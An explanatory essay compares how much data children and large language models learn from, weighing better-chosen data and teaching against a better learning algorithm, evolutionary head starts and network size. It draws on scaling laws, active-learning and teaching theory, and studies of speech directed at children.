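# Do children learn from less data because of how they are taught and what they explore, or because they have a better learning algorithm?

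## The gap in training data between children and AI models, and the candidate explanations

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People are much more sample-efficient than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A 13-year-old who has heard or read roughly 100 million words can hold a conversation, follow a story and pick up the rules of a new board game. The leading models learn by predicting the next piece of text in collections of tens of trillions of words or more.

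Researchers mostly agree about these counts but disagree about the cause. According to the data-and-interaction account, people need little data mainly because their data are well chosen, well timed and interactive: parents talk to children about what is in front of them and answer their questions, and children seek out what they do not yet know. According to the algorithm account, the main reason is that the brain learns more from the same data. The answer affects how much further AI software can improve. If the brain has a better algorithm, engineers could in principle find a similar one and run it on the data they already have, but if the advantage lies in the data, they would first have to collect or create better data.

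Two other explanations compete with these. Evolution may have given infants a head start that no model gets, and the brain may need less data because it is much larger than any artificial network. Rough arithmetic can test both once the size of the gap is known.

### Counting the words

Nobody has recorded everything that one person hears from birth to adulthood, so researchers scale up from samples of daily speech. Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) uses about a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, and about 100,000 a month for children who grow up with little talk around them. Later, reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year.

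The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized collections of text, uses a similar total. Its larger dataset holds 100 million words, about as many as a person might encounter in the first 13 years of life, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025). A child would have to hear about 200 million words a day to get through a training set of one trillion words in the same 13 years.

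In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. It is somewhat shorter than a word on average, but the difference is too small to matter for ratios this large. Patel puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable of their day, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. That ratio is at the top of the range. Developers of leading open models have reported between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times his figure for a person.

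| Learner | Language received | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 5 | 6 to 60 million words | Frank |
| Child aged 13 | about 100 million words | The Transmitter |
| Adult aged 20 | 30 million words (little talk, no reading) to 400 million (much talk, steady reading) | Frank |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens | Frank |
| Frontier models (2026) | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Patel |

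Frank found that language models train on 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as people receive. The models he considered were trained on about a trillion tokens, and training sets have since grown at least tenfold. Children differ about tenfold in how much language they hear, and Frank notes that even those who hear far less can still reason about new tasks. So people's ability to learn from little data does not depend on hearing more language than most children do.

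### Sensory experience and unequal tests

Words are a small part of the data a child receives. Patel estimates that, counting sight, hearing and the other senses, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, so by this estimate the ratio falls to about a thousand.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of training on text alone, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his arithmetic in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each take up roughly 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of a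 little over 100 terabytes.

These estimates differ a thousandfold because they use different units. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 380 million waking seconds before turning 18, so Patel's total works out to between 30 and a few hundred tokens per second. LeCun counts two million bytes per second. His rate is reasonable for the raw signal. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or a little over one megabyte. But most of that signal is redundant. A kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next, and a video model would compress it heavily before learning from it. How much would remain after compression is still an open question, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A fair count would also have to add the images and video that frontier models train on to the models'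 total.

There is still a good reason to count sensory input as part of a child's training data. A child who can already tell dogs from cats by sight only has to learn which word goes with which animal, whereas a model trained on text has to work out what the words refer to from the words around them. Frank calls this benefit grounding, meaning that words are tied to things seen, touched or done. Patel objects that people born blind or deaf lack a large share of this input and still reach the same general intelligence. His claim depends on evidence about how blind and deaf children learn to talk and sign.

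Frank also points out that researchers often test models on complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with a lot of built-in help. This mismatch could account for part of the apparent gap, so he calls for giving both the same tests, such as MEWL, a set of word-learning problems, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which covers infants' expectations about other people. He doesn't estimate how much of the gap this would remove, but he expects some to remain because adults pass most of the tests designed for language models despite having encountered far less text.

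Frank was blunter in a more recent interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). He said that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. In his view, GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, does not come close when trained on the same amount: "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator". His judgement is about open-ended speech, and the BabyLM competition has found that small models do much better on tests of grammar.

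### A head start from evolution

Several hundred million years of natural selection could have given infants what models get from training on the internet. Frank describes two forms of this idea. Some developmental psychologists hold that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. Others believe that the brain's architecture constrains learning so that infants acquire this knowledge quickly from little experience.

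Anything that evolution supplies has to fit in the genome, and Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold as much as a model learns in training. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fill terabytes. His figure for the genome allows one byte for each of roughly three billion DNA letters, but two bits are enough to encode four possible letters, so the total is about 750 megabytes. Patel guesses that current frontier models have around five trillion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 10 terabytes, more than 3,000 times his figure for the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, or roughly 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list the connection strengths of an educated brain, or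 of a newborn's.

This rules out a stored copy of a trained network but little else, because a short set of instructions can produce a great deal of useful structure. Patel thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as how fast each part of the network learns) and good loss functions (the quantities a learner works to reduce). He credits Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, with the view that the loss functions mattered more. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for other people's attention might take little DNA to specify and would guide learning throughout life.

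*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee et al., 2026) provides a rough artificial parallel. Before any training on language, a model trained on grids of cells that change according to simple random rules, which a few lines of code can generate without limit. The model had to infer each rule from what it had seen so far and apply it to what came next. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model with no earlier training, and it did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. So a compact recipe can give a learner a useful starting point. The saving is tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap, but evolution had much more time to produce good recipes.

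On this view, evolution explains where a better learning algorithm came from or, in the case of curiosity and social drives, why children seek out good data, so it is not a separate explanation. Patel adds that a head start of any kind should matter less once both learners have had an education. An adult who can program does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a model that has already read the internet still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill. This contrast is fair for skills that a model has to keep. Within a single session, frontier models often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example, but their parameters do not change, so they lose what they learned when the session ends.

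### A larger network

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance. If one synapse does the work of one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of the frontier models that Patel has in mind, and some researchers suspect that this explains much of its economy. The best-known description of how size and data trade off comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 fitted a formula to the results of many training runs in the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla:

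L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because language is never fully predictable. A small network and a small dataset raise the loss independently, the first through the term in N and the second through the term in D.

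The amount of computation in a training run grows with N times D. Suppose that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it as well as it can. At the best division, a 1 percent increase in N must lower the loss by as much as a 1 percent increase in D, since otherwise the laboratory would gain by moving some of the budget across. A 1 percent increase in N shrinks its term by about 0.34 percent, and a 1 percent increase in D shrinks the other term by about 0.28 percent. The best division is therefore the point at which

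0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28

The parameter term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term.

If the number of parameters grows without limit, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss returns to its original value. Because the data term varies as 1/D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinitely large network would therefore need more than a tenth of the data. Being twenty times larger, as the brain is, would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4.5.

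Since the calculation already lets N go to infinity, it doesn't matter whether a synapse counts as one parameter or a thousand. The exponents do matter, but the fitted values would have to be badly wrong for size alone to reduce the data needed by a factor of 10,000. Both exponents would have to be near 0.075, about a quarter of their fitted values. The starting point matters somewhat more. Developers often train a model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. For a model trained on ten times the recommended text, infinite size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 29.

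This calculation extends a fitted curve far beyond the training runs it was based on. Hoffmann and colleagues trained transformers, the network design that underlies nearly all current language models, and nobody has trained one with 100 trillion parameters on 200 million tokens. A learner of another design could follow a different curve. Patel concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether" and takes this as evidence for a better algorithm, but the constants in the formula depend on the training text as well as the network, so better-chosen data would change the curve too. The calculation shows that size is a minor part of the explanation, but it doesn't show which of the two main explanations is right.

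The formula also helps explain why developers have left the gap in place. Training-compute efficiency measures how few arithmetic operations a learner needs to reach a given level, and it can rise while sample efficiency falls. Because text has been plentiful and computation expensive, laboratories dividing a budget between them have had good reason to use more text. Frank says that sample efficiency has not been a priority for the field.

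### Learning to drive

Comparisons on a single skill look just as bad for machines, and are more disputed. Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while the millions of hours of demonstrations that companies have collected are not enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's roughly 16 years of experience of how objects move, Patel puts the total at least three to four orders of magnitude below the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed.

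Other writers replied in 2026 that most of the gap comes from comparisons of this kind. They argued that 20 hours of driving lessons build on years of learning to see, to predict motion and to guess what other people are about to do. When engineers train a network from random numbers, all of that learning counts toward the data it needs to drive.

A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much such prior knowledge can help. They redrew a simple video game, in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids hazards, so that its objects no longer looked familiar. When the main visual cues were all hidden together, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and many resorted to memorising moves. In a smaller game of the same type, a learning program driven by curiosity did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never relied on them. Much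 of what looks like fast learning in the original game was knowledge the players already had.

The arithmetic for driving is less one-sided than either party suggests. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is over 300 million hours, or about 3,600 times as many, which agrees with Patel. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, or just under seven million hours. That is only about 70 times the teenager's total, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The cars' networks are also small. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, which is several thousand times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. By the Chinchilla formula, a network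 that small needs more data to make up for its size.

Defenders of the algorithm account accept that a teenager brings 16 years of experience to driving lessons. But they argue that no known general-purpose program could spend the equivalent of a childhood wandering through virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 20 or 30 hours. If one could, they think, somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way, because it would have been far easier. Neither side has run the experiment, but those who credit experience suspect that a much larger version of existing methods might succeed, using a network too big to fit in a car.

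Counting prior experience shrinks the gap less in language. The figure of 200 million tokens already covers a whole childhood, so there is no earlier language exposure to add. Only sensory input and whatever evolution supplied are left to count.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Patel leans clearly towards the view that children have a better learning algorithm. He doubts that AI developers have made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years and attributes most of their gains to more and better data. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, puts more emphasis on what learners start with. Frank cites him and his colleagues for the view that constraints on learning present from the outset let basic knowledge emerge quickly.

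The psychologist Alison Gopnik leans towards the explanation based on data and interaction. After researchers in New York trained a model on video from a camera on one baby's head, she told The Irish Times (2024) that its success "may take advantage of the exploration and social learning capacities of babies", even though the model had no such capacities itself. The video it learned from showed what the child had chosen to look at. Caroline Rowland, whose group has published a framework for how children construct language, says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* that engineers who want machines to learn language as people do may have to rethink those machines "from the ground up". Frank treats inherited structure, sensory experience and social interaction as explanations that could all be true.

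Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik also draw on both explanations. In a March 2026 paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they propose combining learning from observation with learning from action, under a controller that decides what to attend to and when to switch. Learning from observation works well with large amounts of data but cannot separate causes from coincidences. Learning from action can, and it can also discover new solutions, but in current systems it takes enormous numbers of attempts. This is a problem for the view that exploration alone explains why children need so little data, because a learner that acts at random wastes most of its trials, and exploration saves data only if something directs it well.

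The proposed controller also makes the explanations harder to tell apart. A rule for choosing what to look at next is part of a learner's algorithm, but it reduces how much data the learner needs by changing which data it receives. Researchers can separate the explanations by varying one factor at a time.

One experiment trains a model on the same words a child heard, in the same order, along with what the child saw at the time. If an ordinary model then learned about as much as the child, the data would explain most of the child's efficiency. If it learned much less, the result would be harder to interpret. Frank has warned that even the best architecture might fail without coherent, interactive talk about the here and now, and a recording preserves only part of that. The recorded parent is responding to the child, so the model gets no reply when it misunderstands.

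The complementary experiment keeps the algorithm fixed and gives the learner control over its data. One copy of a model chooses its own examples, questions or actions. A second, identical copy, called a yoked control, receives exactly the data that the first one chose, and a third gets an ordinary sample. If the first two do equally well and both beat the third, the benefit comes from the data themselves, and a good teacher or a well-edited dataset could provide it. If the first copy does better than the yoked control, the benefit depends on fitting each choice to what that learner has not yet learned. If control halved the data needed, something else would still have to explain a 50,000-fold difference out of a 100,000-fold gap.

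## What choosing examples or having a teacher can save in theory

For problems simple enough to analyse, learning theorists have worked out how much less data a learner needs when it can choose its examples. One of the simplest is to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. Points below the threshold are labelled "no" and all other points are labelled "yes". The learner succeeds if its guess is within 0.001 of the threshold.

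### Finding a threshold

Suppose first that the learner gets random points with correct labels and guesses the lowest point labelled "yes". It fails only if none of its examples fell in the stretch of 0.001 just above the threshold. One random point misses that stretch with probability 0.999, and n points all miss it with probability 0.999^n, which is about e^(−0.001n). For 95 percent confidence this has to be below 0.05, so the learner needs about 3,000 examples. In general, to keep the error below ε with a probability of failure of at most δ, it needs about

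n = (1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

random examples, which here is 1,000 × ln 20.

A learner that chooses its own points can use binary search. It asks about 0.5, and the answer rules out half the line. It then asks about the middle of what remains, and so on. After ten questions, the threshold must lie in a stretch 1/1,024 wide.

A teacher who knows the threshold is 0.618 needs only two examples, such as 0.6176 with the label "no" and 0.6184 with the label "yes", because any guess between them is close enough. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same comparison to argue that teaching needs its own theory.

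| Source of the examples | Needed to get within 0.001 | Needed to get within 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | about 3,000 | about 3 million |
| The learner's own questions | 10 | 20 |
| A teacher who knows the answer | 2 | 2 |

The saving grows with the accuracy required. To get within a millionth of the correct answer, a learner that chooses its examples needs 150,000 times fewer than one that learns from random examples. That ratio is as large as the gap between the amounts of data people and language models learn from.

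In this problem, the choice of data explains essentially all of the difference, because a better algorithm for learning from the random examples could not make it up. Guessing halfway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" would only reduce the 3,000 examples to about 1,500. With n random points, there is still a gap of about 1/n on either side of the threshold, and the examples don't determine where in that gap the threshold lies. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random examples any learner needs here grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

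### Where choosing questions saves little

Binary search works because either answer to each question eliminates half of the possibilities. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) describes similar problems in which no question does this. Suppose a line is divided into 1,000 slices, and the learner has to find an interval that fills one of them by asking whether particular points are inside it. The answer is almost always "no", which rules out only one slice. The learner needs about 500 questions on average and nearly 1,000 in the worst case. Random examples would find the interval with 95 percent confidence after about 3,000 draws, so choosing the points reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of only about three in the worst case.

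A longer interval is much easier to find. If it covers a fifth of the line, about five random questions will find a point inside it, and two binary searches of about ten questions each will then locate its ends. The same method therefore needs about 25 questions for this interval and hundreds for the shorter one. Dasgupta shows that the same is true of straight lines that divide points on a circle into two groups, where a line that cuts the circle near the middle is much easier to learn than one that cuts off a tiny arc.

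Hanneke and Yang found in 2015 that the number of questions a learner needs depends on the star number of its class of hypotheses, a result that *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates. The star number is the largest number of points that one hypothesis can label so that, for each point, another hypothesis disagrees with it about that point and agrees about the rest. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. If the star number is finite and all answers are correct, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If it is infinite, the number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for random examples. Wang and Dughmi note that relatively few classes of hypotheses have a finite star number.

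This rule applies to a learner that picks its questions from existing examples. A learner that can make up examples sometimes does far better. In the problem with the circle, it could imagine a square around the circle and ask about the four corners. If all four answers agree, the line misses the square and so the circle. If they differ, the line crosses two sides of the square, and a binary search along each of them finds the crossing points. The learner then needs a few dozen questions instead of about a thousand. Wang and Dughmi show that made-up questions give no such advantage for intervals, because a "no" far from the interval doesn't show where the interval is.

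In practice, made-up questions can also be vulnerable to noise. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies how to learn a flat boundary between two classes of data in many dimensions. A learner can save labels by asking about points extremely far from any real data, but even an exponentially small amount of noise can make those answers useless.

### Noisy answers

A single wrong answer makes the simple binary search fail, because the search never returns to the half it has ruled out. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the learner can correct for this by asking each question seven times and going with the majority. This raises the total from 10 questions to 70, and the probability that the majority is wrong at any of the ten steps is below 3 percent.

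Noise does much more harm when it falls mainly on the examples that matter. Let ν be the error rate of the best hypothesis, and let ε now be the extra error the learner is allowed beyond that. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that for any class of hypotheses there is some source of data on which even a learner that chooses its questions must ask at least about ν²/ε². *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) strengthened the bound to dν²/ε², where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of hypotheses is.

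With ν at 10 percent and ε at 0.001, ν²/ε² is 10,000. In the case used to prove the stronger bound, about four-fifths of the data have an obvious label. The labels on the rest are almost coin flips, favouring one label by about 51 to 49. Finding out which label is favoured takes on the order of 10,000 answers. Choosing examples can't reduce that number, but it lets the learner skip the obvious ones. The corresponding bound for random examples is dν/ε², so choosing saves a factor of about 1/ν, or ten in this case, if constants are ignored.

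Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested their method on real data, and the savings were closer to this than to those of binary search. When learning to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, their program did about as well as one given all the labels, but used fewer than a third of them. On five other standard datasets, a simpler version used between 40 and 82 percent of the labels and made about as many errors as a learner given all of them, or fewer.

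### Labels and raw experience

These results count only the labels a learner uses. Dasgupta's learner cannot make up points, so to find the threshold it first collects about 3,000 unlabelled points, puts them in order and then searches among them, which takes about 12 labels. It sees as many points as the learner with random examples but needs labels for far fewer of them.

A learner that chooses which examples to have labelled can need more raw data than one that learns from random examples. Dasgupta gives a case in which a rare type of example makes it possible to learn with very few labels. If one example in a million is of this type, the learner has to look through about a million unlabelled examples to find one. With less unlabelled data, it needs as many labels as it would if the examples were chosen at random.

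This limits what the theory can explain about the gap in language data. The figure of 100 million words for a 13-year-old includes all the language the child hears or reads, not just the answers to her questions. A language model needs no separate labels, because the next token in the text serves as the answer. Needing fewer labels therefore doesn't by itself reduce the amount of language counted for either the child or the model. Choosing examples can reduce total experience if the learner can produce the informative example directly, as a child does when she tries out an action or a sentence, or if somebody else brings it to her.

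### What a good teacher can save

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, proposed a measure of how much a teacher can help. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the smallest number of examples that always lets a teacher rule out every concept in the class except the one being taught. The learner only has to pick a concept in the class that fits the examples.

For thresholds on a grid of 1,000 points, the teaching dimension is 2. For intervals on the same grid it is 4, since the teacher can show the two points just inside the ends and the two just outside. The one-point interval that took hundreds of questions to find can be taught with only three examples, the point itself and its two neighbours. But if the teacher must also be able to show that there is no interval, the teaching dimension is 1,000, because any point she leaves out could be an interval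 by itself.

A teacher helps most when a learner has many irrelevant details to ignore. Suppose that objects differ in 100 yes-or-no features and that a new word applies whenever three of those features have particular values. The teacher starts with two objects to which the word applies and which have nothing in common except those three values. This shows that the other 97 features don't matter. She then shows three objects to which the word doesn't apply, each with just one of the three values wrong, which shows that all three are needed. Five examples are enough, and they would still be enough if the objects had a thousand features. The general formula, which *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* takes from Goldman and Kearns, is

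teaching dimension = min(r + 2, n + 1)

where r is the number of relevant features and n is the total. A learner that starts from one positive example and changes the features in batches needs about 25 questions of its own. With random examples, the standard guarantee calls for about 113,000 to get the error below 0.001 with 95 percent confidence.

Some concepts are harder to teach. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) studied logical formulas built only from "and" and "or". Even for formulas of modest size, the teaching dimension grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the best possible teacher would still need an impractical number of examples for some of them.

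### Learners who expect help

The teaching dimension allows for a learner that has no idea it has a teacher. A learner that does know can manage with less. If it expects the teacher to point to the lowest "yes" on the grid, that one example gives away the threshold. With a code agreed in advance, however, a single example could stand for any concept whatever, and nobody would call that learning from examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, show how a learner can form such expectations without a code, by reasoning about what a helpful teacher would do. Their model consists of two equations:

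P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is a set of examples and P(h) is how strongly the learner believed h before seeing the examples. The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner considers. In the first equation, a teacher who wants to convey h prefers examples that would make the learner believe h, and α sets the strength of this preference. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among truthful examples, and when it is very high, she uses only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, applied to a learner who knows how the teacher chooses. Each equation depends on the other, so the usual way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and apply the two in turn until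 the probabilities stop changing.

Shafto and colleagues illustrate the model with a "line game". A hidden segment in a row of three cells has six possible positions, since it can cover one cell, two neighbouring cells or all three. The teacher reveals whether each of two cells is inside the segment. A segment that covers cells 1 and 2 shows the effect more clearly than their worked example, which covers the whole row.

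If the teacher reveals that cell 1 is inside the segment and cell 3 is outside, the segment could cover cell 1 alone or cells 1 and 2. A learner that thinks the teacher picked the two cells at random gives each possibility a 50 percent chance.

A learner that knows the teacher is trying to help can go further. If the segment covered only cell 1, the teacher would have had two better options, since revealing cells 1 and 2, or cells 2 and 3, would have settled the matter. Those two pairs would bring the learner's belief in the right answer to 1, and the pair she actually chose would bring it to only 0.5. By the first equation, she would have chosen that pair with probability 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. If the segment covers cells 1 and 2, all three pairs leave the learner at 50 percent, so she would choose each with probability 1/3. The second equation then gives

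P(cells 1 and 2) = 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.2) = 0.625

Another round of the same reasoning raises this to 69 percent, and with further rounds it approaches 100 percent. Two cells can never prove that the segment covers exactly cells 1 and 2, so here knowing that the teacher is helpful replaces a third example. If the teacher had instead picked the cells at random, the right answer would have been 50 percent and the learner would be overconfident.

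Shafto and colleagues tested the model on adults using games, including one with rectangles. As the model predicts, people who believed a teacher had chosen their examples drew stronger conclusions than the examples alone justified. Whether young children reason the same way has to be tested separately.

### Experiments and causes

In the threshold problem, a learner eventually reaches any desired accuracy from random examples, but observation alone may never be enough to learn what causes what.

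Suppose a toy has a light and a wheel. Both are on 45 percent of the time, both are off 45 percent of the time, and each is on alone 5 percent of the time. The light might control the wheel, with the light on half the time and the wheel matching it nine times out of ten. Or the wheel might control the light in the same way. Both arrangements produce the same percentages, so no one can tell which is right by watching the toy for longer.

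A child can test whether the light controls the wheel or the wheel controls the light by switching the light on herself, whatever the wheel is doing. If the light controls the wheel, the wheel turns 90 percent of the time. If the wheel controls the light, switching on the light doesn't affect the wheel, which turns half the time, as before. In 20 tries, she would expect to see it turn about 18 times in the first case and about 10 in the second.

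Observation can reveal some causal structure. If two independent switches each ring the same bell, each switch is correlated with the bell but not with the other switch. If the bell controlled both switches instead, the switches would be correlated with each other. A learner needs experiments to tell apart causal structures that would produce the same correlations.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that about log₂ N experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, and that in the worst case a learner needs that many. For 1,000 variables, that is about ten experiments. The result assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each experiment can randomize any number of variables at once.

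The number is small for much the same reason as in binary search. Numbering a thousand variables in binary takes ten digits. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1 and leaves the others alone, the second does the same with the second digit, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment sets one and leaves the other free to respond. A learner that can set only one variable at a time may need as many as N − 1 experiments, or 999. Infants are closer to this situation, since they can't set 500 things at random at once. The bound also leaves out repetitions, and with noisy toys each experiment takes many tries.

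Language models can learn about causes without acting themselves, because the text they train on contains many reports of other people's experiments. For example, someone who writes that the lamp went out when she pulled the plug is reporting an intervention and its result. But a model learning this way cannot run an experiment to settle a question nobody has written about.

### Choosing data as part of the algorithm

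A rule for choosing questions is part of the learner's algorithm, as is the controller that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose. Wang and Dughmi define a learning strategy as the rule for selecting questions together with the rule for turning the answers into a hypothesis. By that definition, going from 3,000 random examples to a binary search with ten improves the algorithm, even though it improves only the data.

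Choosing examples well can also take a lot of computation. Dasgupta calls his general method "hopelessly intractable" and uses it only to prove what is possible. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives a method that needs at most about log |H| times as many labels as the best possible method, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. It also proves that doing better in general is NP-hard, so a fast method that does better is unlikely to exist. A child who asks good questions must therefore have some effective shortcut for finding them, and that shortcut is part of how her brain learns.

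A teacher's choices come from outside the learner, so they seem to belong more clearly to the data than the learner's own choices do. In the binary search, only two of the ten points matter in the end, the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and a teacher could have shown just those two. The learner needed the other eight only because it didn't know where to look. A yoked control that received all ten labelled points would find the threshold just as well.

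But how much a learner gains from teaching depends on its algorithm. In the line game, the learner that expected help and the one that didn't saw the same two cells, and only the first moved beyond 50 percent. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns for strings of characters, by giving examples of strings that match and strings that don't. Their examples came in meaningful clusters, which a program would overlook if it treated each example as an independent random draw. The researchers added reasoning about how people teach so that an existing learning algorithm could use these clusters.

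The distinction between "data" and "algorithm" is therefore not clean, but engineers could still reproduce good questioning more easily than good teaching. Once they have found a good rule for choosing questions, they can easily copy it into any number of programs. A teacher can convey a threshold with just two examples only because someone has already found it.

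## What children hear and see in daily life, and what happens when some of it is missing

In theory, a helpful teacher can save a learner thousands of examples. Parents' simple, repetitive talk about whatever the child is looking at could have a similar effect, even though few parents intend it to. Researchers have recorded what children hear and see at home and studied children who grow up without some of it.

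### Recording a child's day

Most recent studies use a small audio recorder that the child wears in a vest pocket for up to 16 hours. Software from LENA, an American non-profit organisation, estimates how many words adults said nearby, how often the child made speech-like sounds and how often the child and adults took turns. It doesn't identify what anyone said or whom they were talking to, so a person has to listen and write that down. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, drew on more than 500 hours of recordings from southern Mexico. Each minute took about 50 minutes to transcribe, and they transcribed about ten hours.

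Older transcripts are available in CHILDES, a public archive that computer modellers often treat as a collection of speech to children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that much of it is speech by children. Estimates of how much speech children hear also depend on which speech is counted. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, measured four times as much speech when they included background and overlapping voices as when they counted only clear, nearby speech.

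Recordings can show that children who hear more talk know more words, but not that the talk is the reason. Talkative parents may pass on genes that help their children learn words quickly. A child who babbles and asks questions also gets more answers, so the child's talking can increase the parent's. Circumstances such as money trouble could also make a parent talk less and hold the child back in other ways. Roby and Scott (2022), in *Financial concern reduces child directed speech in a socioeconomically diverse sample*, had 166 parents look at a picture book with their young children. Parents said less towards the end of the month, when Americans report the most financial strain.

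### How adults talk to children

Child-directed speech, the way adults talk to infants and toddlers, is similar in many parts of the world. In 2022, Hilton, Moser and colleagues compared 1,615 recordings of speech and song from 410 people in 21 societies and found that adults tended to raise their pitch for infants. Child-directed speech is also short and repetitive. Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman reported in 1977 that 15 American mothers averaged about four words per utterance with their toddlers and about twelve with the researcher. In a 2003 study of twelve English mothers, Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello found that about half of the mothers' utterances began with one of 52 short phrases, such as "What's" or "Are you".

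These habits should make words easier to find. Speech has no reliable gaps between words, but a child doesn't have to separate a word from its neighbors when it is said alone. Brent and Siskind found in 2001 that about 9 percent of mothers' utterances to infants were single words. How often a mother had said a word by itself was a better predictor of whether her child would later use it than how often she had said it overall.

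The case that child-directed speech helps children learn is weaker for grammar. Newport and her colleagues found that fewer than a third of mothers' utterances to their children were plain statements, compared with nearly nine-tenths of their utterances to the researcher. Most of the rest were questions, commands and fragments, which would be an odd place to start teaching English sentence structure. Casillas and colleagues note that many studies link the amount of child-directed speech to vocabulary, but far fewer link it to grammar.

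The variety of speech children hear seems to matter as well as the amount. *Exploring the relationships among language input-output, vocabulary knowledge, and English Reading development* summarises a study in which Meredith Rowe recorded parents in 50 families with their children at 18, 30 and 42 months. Features of the parent's speech, such as the variety of words, predicted the child's vocabulary a year later, even after she allowed for how much the parent talked, the family's social position and the words the child already knew.

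### What infants see

Head-mounted cameras show that what infants see changes as they grow. In 2016, Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith analysed video from 34 American infants between one month and two years old. The youngest often had faces in view, while the older ones more often saw hands, usually holding or touching something. In related recordings from the same laboratory, infants under three months had faces in view for about 15 minutes of every hour, compared with about six minutes for infants near their first birthday. Three people accounted for most of the faces.

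Babies get long practice with a few faces first and with objects later, although nobody plans this sequence. A baby sees whoever leans over her until she can sit up and reach, and then she sees what people do with objects.

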